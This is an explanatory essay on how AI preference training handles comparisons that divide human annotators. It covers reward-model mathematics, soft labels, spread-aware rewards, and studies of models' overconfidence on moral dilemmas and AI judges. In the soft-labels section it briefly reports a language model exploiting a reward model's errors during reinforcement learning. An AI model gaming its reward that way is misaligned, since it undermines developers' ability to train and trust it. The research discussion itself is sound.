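
The slope of this function is (q − p) / (q × (1 − q)). It is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the loss is lowest when the prediction q equals the share p. On a 60–40 pair, the loss is 0.67 for a prediction of 60% and 1.23 for a prediction of 95%. Training on individual labels therefore pushes predictions toward the spread of human judgments rather than the uncertainty that the arguments warrant, and it penalizes overconfidence about a divided public.

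If the developer replaces the labels with the majority's choice, p becomes 0 or 1, and so does the training target, however people split.

If the developer deletes the pair, the loss doesn't penalize any prediction about it, so the model has to extrapolate from clear pairs. It might learn from these that answers respecting a patient's wishes beat answers that ignore them 95% of the time, and that answers protecting life beat careless ones 99% of the time. In a Bradley-Terry model, those figures correspond to reward gaps of 2.9 and 4.6. If the model adds up such considerations, it will give the answer that protects the father's life a reward 1.7 higher than the answer that respects his wishes, and predict that 84% of people prefer it. That could be right, but the clear pairs don't show how people weigh the two considerations against each other.

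### Reward models on contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models give the two responses in a contested pair closer scores. They trained Bradley-Terry models based on Llama 3 8B on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using either majority labels or every annotator's label. They measured each model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to the response it scored higher, on 500 new pairs from the same dataset.

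The last column of the table shows how well the reward gap identifies pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. It is the chance that a randomly chosen pair of this kind has a smaller gap than one randomly chosen from the rest, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Dataset and labels | Confidence when annotators agreed | Confidence when most called it a tie | Success at identifying strong disagreement |
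|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, majority | 79% | 66% | 46% |
| MultiPref, all labels | 67% | 58% | 44% |
| HelpSteer2, majority | 75% | 67% | 48% |
| HelpSteer2, all labels | 72% | 63% | 49% |

Every model did slightly worse than chance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reward models treat contested pairs much like pairs people agree on, even when they learn from every label.

The models did recognize ties to some extent, since their confidence was lower on tied pairs. A plausible explanation is that responses tend to tie when they are similar, whereas responses that divide people often differ as much as a good answer differs from a bad one. A reward model can detect similarity from the text, but it can recognize a contested pair only if it has learned which differences people disagree about.

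Training on all the labels made the models less confident in general, not just on contested pairs. On MultiPref, confidence fell to 67% even on pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice. The model agreed with 65% of individual labels, so its confidence may have been about right on average. It resembles the model that always predicts 75%.

This is consistent with the mathematics of log loss, which describes the best possible predictions, not what a model will learn from 10,000 pairs. The labels did contain usable information about disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict a range of scores for each response, its success at identifying strong disagreement on MultiPref rose to 62%, with no loss of accuracy.

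AI judges have a similar weakness. On MultiPref, an AI judge that could declare a tie picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs that divided annotators and 73.1% of the pairs on which they agreed. When annotators were divided between a response that complied with a risky request and one that refused, the judge favored compliance in 68% of cases and refusal in 18%. A developer who replaces annotators with such a judge will make many contested pairs look clear before applying any filter.

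### The kidney choices again

Few of the pairs in those datasets raise a moral question. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2024 or 2025 on 14 of the kidney choices that McElfresh and colleagues had given to people. Each model answered the full set 60 times.

When they had to pick a patient, people went against the majority 17.3% of the time. The rate for models ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a model, "the majority" seems to mean its own most common answer, so its rate measures consistency rather than agreement with most people. Claude 3.5 Haiku favored patients with fewer dependents, contrary to most people. If the rate measured disagreement with the public, consistently opposing it on even one of the 14 choices would have produced a rate of at least 7.1%, above the 6.2% reported.

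One objection is that comparing one model with many people is unfair, since a single person's answers may be steady too. Dickerson and colleagues reply that they don't regard a model as a population, but make the comparison because one deployed model may advise on very many cases. That is a good reason to care about the spread of the model's answers, but it doesn't show that steady answers are a sign of overconfidence.

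The models look less unusual when compared with individuals. People who repeated a kidney choice days later changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time on average. The figures above imply that two runs of the same model would differ in at most 0.5% to 12% of cases, depending on the model. Some models are much steadier than a typical person, and others may be about as steady. The comparison is rough because the people and the models faced different choices.

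The models' handling of trade-offs is a stronger sign of a problem. Dickerson and colleagues also tested the models on choices from an earlier study, where people either nearly all agreed or were divided. Models matched people when one patient was better in every respect. When the considerations conflicted, most models often favored the patient most people rejected, and did so consistently.

In another test, patients were young or old, light or heavy drinkers, and either healthy or in remission from cancer. People tended to put age first, but sometimes chose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and was in remission. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. A model that follows a single feature this strictly will rarely treat a choice as close.

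### Teaching a model to flip a coin

Dickerson and colleagues also let the models flip a coin instead of picking a patient. Most hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped it most often, but still much less often than people did. When the researchers replaced the coin with other ways of declining, such as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information", the models still rarely declined.

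To test whether models could learn indecision, the researchers fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 decisions in which 132 people either picked a patient or flipped a coin. None of the models had flipped a coin before this training. Afterwards they often did, but more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they did not flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person had.

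These error rates are close to what chance would produce. If people flip the coin in 30% of cases, as in the original survey, and a model flips it in a random 25%, then the person will have picked a patient in 70% of the cases where the model flips, and the model will miss 75% of the person's flips. The models seem to have learned roughly how often people are undecided, but little about which cases they are undecided about.

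Some of the mismatch was unavoidable, because each test answer came from one person, and someone else might have answered differently about the same two patients. The best fine-tuned model predicted 66% of the answers correctly, about as many as a small neural network and a decision tree trained only on the kidney data. A fairer test would ask many people about each pair of patients and compare how often they flip the coin with how often the model does.

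### Everyday dilemmas

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used the Reddit forum that supplied part of the ETHICS dataset, but included posts that divided readers. They collected 51,776 verdicts on 1,618 posts and had an AI model rewrite the posts so that other models would be less likely to recognize them. Then they asked ten models for as many verdicts on each post as people had given.

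On average, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from the GPT models differed from the human share by 25 percentage points. The difference was small when nearly all people agreed and rose to 34 points when they were almost evenly divided. Even a panel of different models was off by about 30 points on the most divisive posts. The models often gave a single verdict, usually that the conduct was acceptable.

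The difference grows partly because of how it is calculated. A model that always gives the majority's verdict is off by 5 points when 95% of people agree and by 50 when they are evenly split, so any decisive model will look worse as consensus falls. The result shows that models are decisive even on contested questions, but not that they reason worse about them.

Russo and colleagues also discarded three of the forum's five verdicts from a dataset built to study moral disagreement. These verdicts, which say that everyone was in the wrong, that nobody was, or that more information is needed, are the closest to a tie. They report that the three made up 1.4% of the total, but the shares they give for the other two verdicts add up to only 90%.

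Models and people differed in their explanations as well as their verdicts. The ten values that models mentioned most often made up 82% of all the values in their explanations, compared with 35% for people's ten most common. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and Machidon, 2026) similarly found that people and models relied on different moral grounds in 500 cases derived from ETHICS. A model could therefore reproduce a 60–40 split in people's verdicts without representing why they disagree.

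### Recognizing that someone is torn

In *CLASH*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can recognize indecision when a text describes it. They collected 345 high-stakes dilemmas and wrote descriptions of characters with different values. A model had to say whether a given character would find an action acceptable, answering "yes", "no" or "ambiguous".

The right answer was "ambiguous" for characters who gave both sides equal weight, and "yes" or "no" for those who saw merit in both but prioritized one.

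| Model | Correct when the character is torn | Correct when the character leans one way |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 93% |
| GPT-5 | 24% | 95% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% | 94% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 51% | 95% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 12% | 97% |
| Mistral 123B | 63% | 85% |

GPT-5 and DeepSeek 3.1 did worse on the characters who were torn than random guessing, which would get 33% right. Three people who answered the same questions agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.985), so the dilemmas weren't obscure.

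Models that reason at length before answering generally did better on characters with a clear leaning and worse on torn ones, though Claude 4 Sonnet was an exception. The reasoning of Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek 3.1 often included hedges such as "might be acceptable" even when the final answer was definite.

CLASH suggests that models have trouble giving an uncertain answer even when the question makes the uncertainty plain and they have an option for expressing it. It doesn't test whether a model knows what divides the public, because the text states what each character values.

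### Tests of newer models

For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked 25 models, including Gemini 3 Flash, for advice on 2,262 social dilemmas. In one, a manager wondered whether to admit sharing the team's fear of layoffs. For each dilemma, ten people chose the better of two actions, and each model answered 20 times.

Where people split evenly, a model's 20 answers agreed with one another more than 91% of the time on average. Models from ten families also tended to give the same advice, with agreement of at least 83%. If each model had picked an action at random, average agreement would have been 62%. Users who ask another assistant for a second opinion are therefore likely to get the same advice.

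Taubenfeld and colleagues told the models to commit to one action, because models otherwise tend to hedge on dilemmas. Their result shows how models respond when a user insists on a recommendation, but not whether they would acknowledge the difficulty without that instruction. Hedging doesn't prove that models recognize contested questions, since they might also hedge on questions with a clear answer.

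*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. For 19 of the models, the median probability of breaking the rule was below 50%. Newer models from most companies kept to the rules more firmly than older ones. A 2023 study with the same method had found models much less certain. Letting models reason before answering made little difference.

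Sauter and Schirmer surveyed 132 people on 20 of these dilemmas and classed the human response to each as favoring the rule, favoring the violation, or ambiguous. They classed the models' responses the same way. The best model from each company matched the human class in only 35% to 65% of cases.

However, someone may stick to a rule and refuse to kill the gang leader because they are unsure whether the killing is justified. A test that records only the chosen action can't distinguish this caution from certainty.

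The measured probabilities also depend on the prompt. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put a short, irrelevant story, such as one about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, before each dilemma. In ambiguous dilemmas, this changed the probability of an action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Three of the four models were small, but the fourth was GPT-4.1. A model's apparent confidence in a moral view may therefore reflect the prompt.

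### Whether filtering is the cause

None of these studies compares a model trained on filtered comparisons with an otherwise identical model trained on the full set, so they don't show whether filtering caused the models' decisiveness.

Two results make it plausible that filtering contributes. Chen and colleagues' translation model gave extreme probabilities to near-ties after training only on clear pairs. In Dickerson and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on a few thousand human decisions, including coin flips, made models that had never flipped a coin do so often. Both results show that what the training data contain about indecision matters. But fine-tuning can add a behavior that was missing for another reason, so the second result doesn't show that filtering kept the original models from flipping coins.

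Zhang and colleagues' results are evidence against filtering as the main cause. Their datasets included the pairs that divided annotators, but the reward models failed to recognize such pairs. Training on majority labels doesn't fully explain the failure either, because it persisted when the models learned from every label.

Later training may be a larger cause. As in the example of the dying father, preference training with a small β can turn a slight majority into a near-certain answer even if developers keep every pair. Suppose 60% of people prefer one of two answers, and an ideal model is equally likely to give either before training. With a β of 0.1, it would give the majority's answer in 98% of its replies after training. It might still predict the 60–40 split correctly if asked about public opinion.

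Training on moral arguments can have a similar effect. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a model to argue about dilemmas and to reward its own arguments, which made it more decisive but also more pliable. The paper took 156 dilemmas from classic books and used a logic program to check that a person could fulfill either of two duties but not both. Each dilemma appeared with five ethical theories, including utilitarianism and care ethics. A model that practices on cases with no possible compromise may learn to take a side even if no human comparisons were discarded.

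Researchers could separate these causes by training copies of one model on the same preference data, with the contested moral pairs kept, deleted or given majority labels. As a control, they could train another copy with the same number of randomly chosen pairs deleted. They could then prompt each copy for its advice on moral questions and for an estimate of how people's opinions on them are split.

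### Should a model mirror the public?

Even a perfect measurement of how models differ from people would not show that developers should close the gap. The best reason to close it is that a model advises so many people. As Taubenfeld and colleagues point out, a model that always takes the same side on a divisive question pushes millions of users in one direction. Dickerson and colleagues add that a single confident answer can make one reasonable view look authoritative and leave people less able to contest it. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) likewise warns that pushing models toward a single moral answer could suppress trade-offs that depend on relationships and culture.

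Public disagreement doesn't prove that a question is open. Americans were divided over slavery in the 1850s, and that was no reason to think it might be acceptable. Agreement doesn't prove that a question is settled either, because in many earlier societies few people with any power objected to slavery. A model well calibrated to public opinion in either case would have been badly wrong about slavery.

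The reasons for a disagreement matter more than its size. If people still disagree after they have the same facts and have heard the other side, that is some reason for doubt. Disagreement is a much weaker reason for doubt if one side is misinformed or has something to gain. Vote shares don't show which kind of disagreement it is. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a discussion of OpenAI's rules for its models, objects to letting popular opinion determine which views count, and suggests that models separate factual claims from value judgments instead of just presenting two sides.

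Matching a model to public opinion also requires choosing which public to match. The kidney studies relied mostly on people in rich Western countries, and Russo and colleagues relied on users of one Reddit forum. A model that reproduced either group's opinions would still misrepresent many of the people who use it.

Answering in proportion to public opinion would also be odd in practice. The daughter who asks about her dying father might hear on Monday that the family should stop treatment and on Tuesday that it should continue, and neither answer would tell her that people disagree. It would be more useful to explain the considerations on each side and say that thoughtful people disagree. Taubenfeld and colleagues don't recommend sampling advice from public opinion either, and they consider it an open question how models should behave when there is real disagreement.

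A model may need to predict public opinion even if it shouldn't copy it. It has to predict where people disagree in order to warn a user that others will see a question differently, or to detect that its own answer is unusual. Contested pairs are direct evidence of where people disagree, whichever side is right.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 29, 2026 version, OpenAI says that models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

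Two of the five values in the new version apply to contested questions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says that honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. For the question about the dying father, these values seem to favor explaining the choice over giving a verdict, but neither requires a model's answers to match the spread of public opinion.

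OpenAI is also wary of imposing its own moral views. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says OpenAI doesn't train models to decide which instructions to obey based on its view of what is good for society, because that would put the company in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The passage is about when models should follow instructions, so it gives only indirect guidance on what they should say about a moral dispute.

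In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes many of the spec's new examples because their answers are too obvious to show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. If so, the examples have the same weakness as filtered preference data, which contain many clear cases and few hard ones.

OpenAI compared its rules, the Spec, with public opinion and reported in August 2025 that people agreed with a model's Spec-based rankings of responses about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on the principles about honesty and humility, which include expressing uncertainty. But the model had trained on data related to human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. It is also unclear from the 80% average whether the disagreements were spread evenly or concentrated on moral questions.

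## Ways to keep contested comparisons and use them

Keeping a contested comparison can mean recording how people judged it, representing their disagreement in a model, or having an AI system act differently because of it. Developers can do any of these without the others. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgments per pair, each with a written reason of 10 to 50 words, but trained their reward models on a single averaged verdict. A reward model can represent disagreement, but that won't affect users if the developer trains the language model only on the reward model's average scores. A company can tell its assistant to present both sides of the abortion debate without having any data on how people disagree.

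### Recording more than a winner

Annotators who prefer neither response should be able to say why. The options "equally good", "both bad", "torn" and "not enough information" cover most cases, but existing questionnaires tend to merge some of them. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) gave annotators a "Tie" option and a separate one for "Both bad / cannot judge", so two wrong answers got the same label as an item that nobody could judge reliably. HelpSteer3-Preference had an option for "neither response is valid", but excluded the whole pair from the dataset if even one annotator chose it.

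Another method is to let raters mark every option they consider reasonable instead of picking one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call the marked options a response set in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. A "maybe" option could provide the same information if the instructions tell raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

Extra options need separate testing when AI models do the annotating. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models ranked lists of preferences and asked questions that the lists sometimes couldn't answer. The models often answered these by making an assumption. When neither of two bundles of items was clearly better, they almost always chose the one containing the best single item, even if it was the only item in its bundle and the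 other bundle had 20. When given a "not enough information" option, Gemini 2.5 Pro got better at spotting unanswerable questions, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet started choosing it for answerable ones too.

For the ten annotators who judged the two answers about the dying father, a fuller record could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Response A | Follow the father's wish to stop treatment |
| Response B | Continue while any chance of recovery remains |
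| A is better | 4 people, 1 of them strongly |
| B is better | 3 people, 2 of them strongly |
| Equally good | 1 person |
| Both bad | Nobody |
| Torn | Nobody |
| Not enough information | 1 person: "How long could he live?" |
| Other | 1 person: "Strangers shouldn't decide this" |
| Asked again two weeks later | 4 of 5 people gave the same answer |
| Use in training | Left out of reward model training because agreement was below 70% |

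The dataset would also list each person's answers under an anonymous number, so researchers could see whether the same people disagree on other pairs. Outsiders can use the last row to count the comparisons a filter removed from each subject. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* calls on developers to publish individual labels and notes that NVIDIA did so for HelpSteer2 after first releasing only averages.

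A developer who keeps every label also keeps the careless ones. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, only 68% of repeated comparisons had the same result both times. Developers can screen for carelessness without looking at who disagrees with whom. The same researchers dropped 151 of 972 judgments for reasons such as missing data and failed attention checks. A rule like that doesn't target minority views, though it will miss many honest mistakes. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, telling mistakes from real differences is still hard, and annotators' written reasons only partly solve the problem.

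Cost is a more serious objection. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) estimated that an evaluation needs between 500 and 50,000 ratings for a statistically significant result, depending on the measure and the method of simulating raters, sometimes with 40 or 100 ratings per item. *Who and What?* (2026) supports collecting many labels per item but acknowledges that groups with little funding may not be able to afford it. It suggests concentrating the budget on particular sets of items, which could make the cost manageable. If 500 of 10,000 pairs raise a moral question, collecting ten labels on each of those and three on each of the rest takes 33,500 labels, only 12% more than collecting three on every pair.

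### Soft labels

The simplest way to represent disagreement is a soft label, which replaces the single winner with the share of people who prefer response A. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) obtains this share from several raters' votes or from a model's estimate. The raw share is unreliable when there are few votes, so Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, use a Bayesian estimate that accounts for the number of votes. For example, if every share is equally likely beforehand, the estimate is (votes for A + 1) / (total votes + 2). Three votes out of three then give a soft label of 80%, and 30 out of 30 give 97%.

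One objection to soft labels is that they weaken the training signal, because they train the model to prefer the winner less strongly. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides a test. It compares Bradley-Terry models trained on soft labels with ones trained on majority labels, using RewardBench, where one response is meant to be clearly better, and a set of human preferences from Chatbot Arena. The last column gives the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. Lower is better, and a model that always predicts 50% scores 0.25.

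| Training data | Labels | Accuracy, RewardBench | Accuracy, human preferences | Brier score, human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Soft | 71.7% | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref | Majority | 75.9% | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3 | Soft | 79.4% | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3 | Majority | 77.7% | 60.3% | 0.285 |

The objection holds in one of four comparisons. The MultiPref model lost four points of accuracy on RewardBench with soft labels, but soft labels did slightly better in the other three comparisons. Soft labels also gave better probabilities for human preferences on both datasets, although three of the four models did worse on that measure than a constant guess of 50%. When Fang and colleagues used reward models trained on MultiPref for reinforcement learning, the one with majority labels deteriorated quickly as the language model learned to exploit its errors, while the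 one with soft labels held up better.

Soft labels, like the reward gap in a Bradley-Terry model, can't distinguish indifference from conflict, no matter how many votes are collected. Suppose nearly everyone finds two wordings of a condolence card equally good, while people split evenly into two firm camps over the answers about the dying father. If ties count as half a vote for each side, both pairs get a soft label of 50%.

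### Rewards with a spread

Zhang and colleagues represent the difference by giving each response a range of possible rewards instead of a single score. Their mean-variance model predicts an average reward μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. During training, the difference between the two rewards in a pair follows a normal distribution:

r_A − r_B ~ N(μ_A − μ_B, σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

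The correlation ρ is higher when more annotators called the pair a tie, since people tend to judge similar responses alike. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything larger as a significant preference for A. The same cutoffs apply to B with the signs reversed. The model uses these cutoffs to predict a probability for each label, and training brings these probabilities closer to the shares of annotators who gave each label.

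The next table applies those cutoffs to the two invented pairs, with standard deviations chosen for illustration.

| | Two condolence cards | Two answers about the father |
|---|---|---|
| Soft label | 50% | 50% |
| Average difference in reward | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of the difference | 0.3 | 3 |
| Ties | 90% | 13% |
| Slight preferences, both directions | 10% | 25% |
| Significant preferences, both directions | 0% | 62% |

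The spread can't show whether the people behind those significant preferences would repeat them, which takes repeated questions.

Zhang and colleagues tested how reliably their models rate strongly contested pairs as more divisive than other pairs. They measured this with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

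On MultiPref, the mean-variance model reached an AUROC of 0.615, 0.16 higher than the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels. Both had an accuracy of 66%. On HelpSteer2, the best result came from a model that predicts how many annotators would give a response each score from 1 to 5. It treats a response as divisive if both 1s and 5s are likely. Its AUROC was 0.648, also 0.16 higher than the best single-score model, but its accuracy was about two points lower.

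The gain is large partly because the single-score models did worse than guessing. An AUROC of 0.615 is still low. If the model's ratings follow bell curves and a developer flags the 11% of MultiPref pairs rated most divisive, only about one flagged pair in five will be strongly contested, compared with one in nine when picking at random. That is too unreliable for deciding which pairs to delete, but it could help a developer choose which to send to more annotators.

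The recorded ties and strengths seem to matter as much as the form of the model. Zhang and colleagues also trained a mean-variance model only on which response won. Its AUROC on MultiPref was 0.549 and its accuracy fell to 53%. This model also differed from their other one by treating the two rewards in a pair as independent, but Fang and colleagues prove that winners alone can't determine the spread. If all the averages and standard deviations double, every predicted probability of winning stays the same. On an evenly split pair, that probability is 50% whatever the spread, so votes provide the least information about the spread on the pairs where it matters most.

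Fang and colleagues solve this by adding a rough quality grade for each response: bad, normal or good. Suppose rewards below −1 count as bad and rewards above 1 count as good. If 16% of grades are bad and 16% are good, the average reward is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. If both shares rise to 31%, the average is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. Reward models that estimate a spread scored between 78% and 82% on RewardBench when trained on MultiPref with these grades, compared with 73% without them. But the grades came from other AI models, so the spread may partly reflect unpredictability in those models' grading rather than disagreement among people. Human annotators could supply such grades while they compare the responses.

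A third approach uses several reward models. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a small set of them so that, for each pair of responses, the weighted share of models that score the first response higher matches the share of people who prefer it. They prove that a small set can match these shares closely, and that removing the most extreme models only slightly worsens the match. Unlike a spread around an average, each reward model represents one consistent outlook.

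These outlooks need not belong to real groups of people. If half the public favors blunt medical advice and half favors strict privacy rules, the two halves could be the same people or different people, and the vote shares would be the same either way. Halpern and colleagues also assume that no reward model produces a tie, so their method would represent the indifferent readers of the condolence cards as two opposed camps.

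### What the system should do

Once a model can recognize a contested question, the developer has to decide how the system should respond. It can ask the user a question, present several views, adapt to the user, or settle on one answer. The best choice depends on why people disagree.

Asking a clarifying question makes sense when the disagreement comes from missing information, as it did in about a fifth of the contested pairs that Zhang and colleagues examined. An assistant could ask the daughter whether her father has put his wishes in writing. However, AI judges penalize such questions. On unclear requests, one judge scored answers that covered several interpretations at 8.5 out of 10 on average, but clarifying questions at only 6.9. These scores are evidence about the judge rather than about what users want, but a developer who trains on them will teach the assistant not to ask.

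Presenting several views suits questions on which informed people still disagree. The evidence that it helps is limited but encouraging. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites a 2024 experiment in which a language model turned people's written opinions on divisive political issues into shared statements and helped small groups find common ground. Halpern and colleagues suggest either showing an answer from each outlook or combining them into one statement. A list of views can mislead if it gives equal space to a position that rests on a factual mistake.

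Adapting to the user works well for matters of taste, which make up most of the disagreement in general-purpose data. Someone who likes short answers can have them without affecting anyone else. Adapting is riskier for moral and political questions, where an assistant that always shares the user's outlook may leave it unchallenged. Halpern and colleagues keep their set of reward models small partly to avoid such echo chambers.

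A reward model with a spread also lets a system choose more cautiously, by picking the answer with the best pessimistic estimate. Fang and colleagues calculate this estimate by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the average reward. If the multiple is 1.28, an answer with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 scores −0.56, and loses to a safer answer with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which scores 0.36. In their tests, answers selected this way scored higher on another reward model. On moral questions, this method would favor answers that few people dislike, and those may be evasive.

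Sometimes a single policy is unavoidable. If an assistant sampled from public opinion to decide whether to give instructions that some people consider dangerous, anyone could get them by asking repeatedly. According to Zhang and colleagues, developers often choose a consistent rule, such as refusing whenever any user thinks the model should. The effect of such a rule depends on how many people the developer consults. If 10% of the public would refuse a request, at least one of five annotators will object 41% of the time, and at least one of 20 will object 88% of the time. A better rule would set a threshold for the share of people who object and weigh how serious the harm would be if they were right.

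A developer can make a single decision and still keep a record of the disagreement. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* compares this to a court, which issues one binding ruling and publishes the dissenting opinions with it. A developer could likewise publish the vote behind a refusal rule and the main arguments against it, which would make the rule easier to revise later.

### Contested items in tests

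Zhang and colleagues recommend removing contested items from general benchmarks that an AI model scores. This is consistent with keeping them for training, because a benchmark of this kind has to pick a winner, and on a contested item the judge's own bias decides which response wins. Among the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, whenever one response complied and another refused, the judge preferred the one that complied. Models that asked the user to clarify an unclear request lost in five of six cases. In MultiPref, the judge also favored some kinds of refusal over others. Refusals that encouraged professional help won 77% of contested comparisons, while those that plainly stated the model's inability to comply won 22%.

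Removing contested comparisons from a benchmark stops it from penalizing a reasonable policy. It also takes nothing away from what a model can learn, whereas deleting them from training data removes the evidence that people disagree. A benchmark made up only of clear comparisons still can't reveal overconfidence on contested ones, so the removed items could form a separate test that compares a model's predictions with the spread of human answers.

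Some benchmarks now include a simple form of ambiguous comparison, in which several answers are equally correct. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 102 prompts of this kind, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between the two groups should be larger than the differences among the correct answers. A model that gives "red" a 5, "green" a 2 and "brown" a 1 meets the first requirement but not the second.

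Scores on the ties part depended heavily on the training data. Reward models based on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 62% and 56% after training on two different preference datasets, and 88% after training on both. But this part covers only equally correct answers, not moral disagreement. For the safety part, Malik and colleagues left out several debatable categories, including subjective matters and unclear requests. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) later dropped all 102 ties prompts because they didn't fit its evaluation method.

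Forced choice can also lead developers to pick the wrong AI judge. Suppose people rate 100 comments as toxic or not toxic. The answer is clear for 60 of them. For the other 40, people consider both answers reasonable but choose "toxic" when they have to pick one. Judge X agrees with people on the 60 clear comments and also rates both answers as reasonable for the other 40, but chooses "not toxic" for those when it has to pick one. Judge Y gets 20 of the clear comments wrong and chooses "toxic" for the 40. By forced choice, X agrees with people 60% of the time and Y 80%, so the developer picks Y.

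Guerdan and colleagues tested this with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models in the final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025). The judges that looked best under forced choice performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. Developers who use AI judges to label or filter preference pairs could therefore introduce this error before training begins, even if they first collected human judgments.
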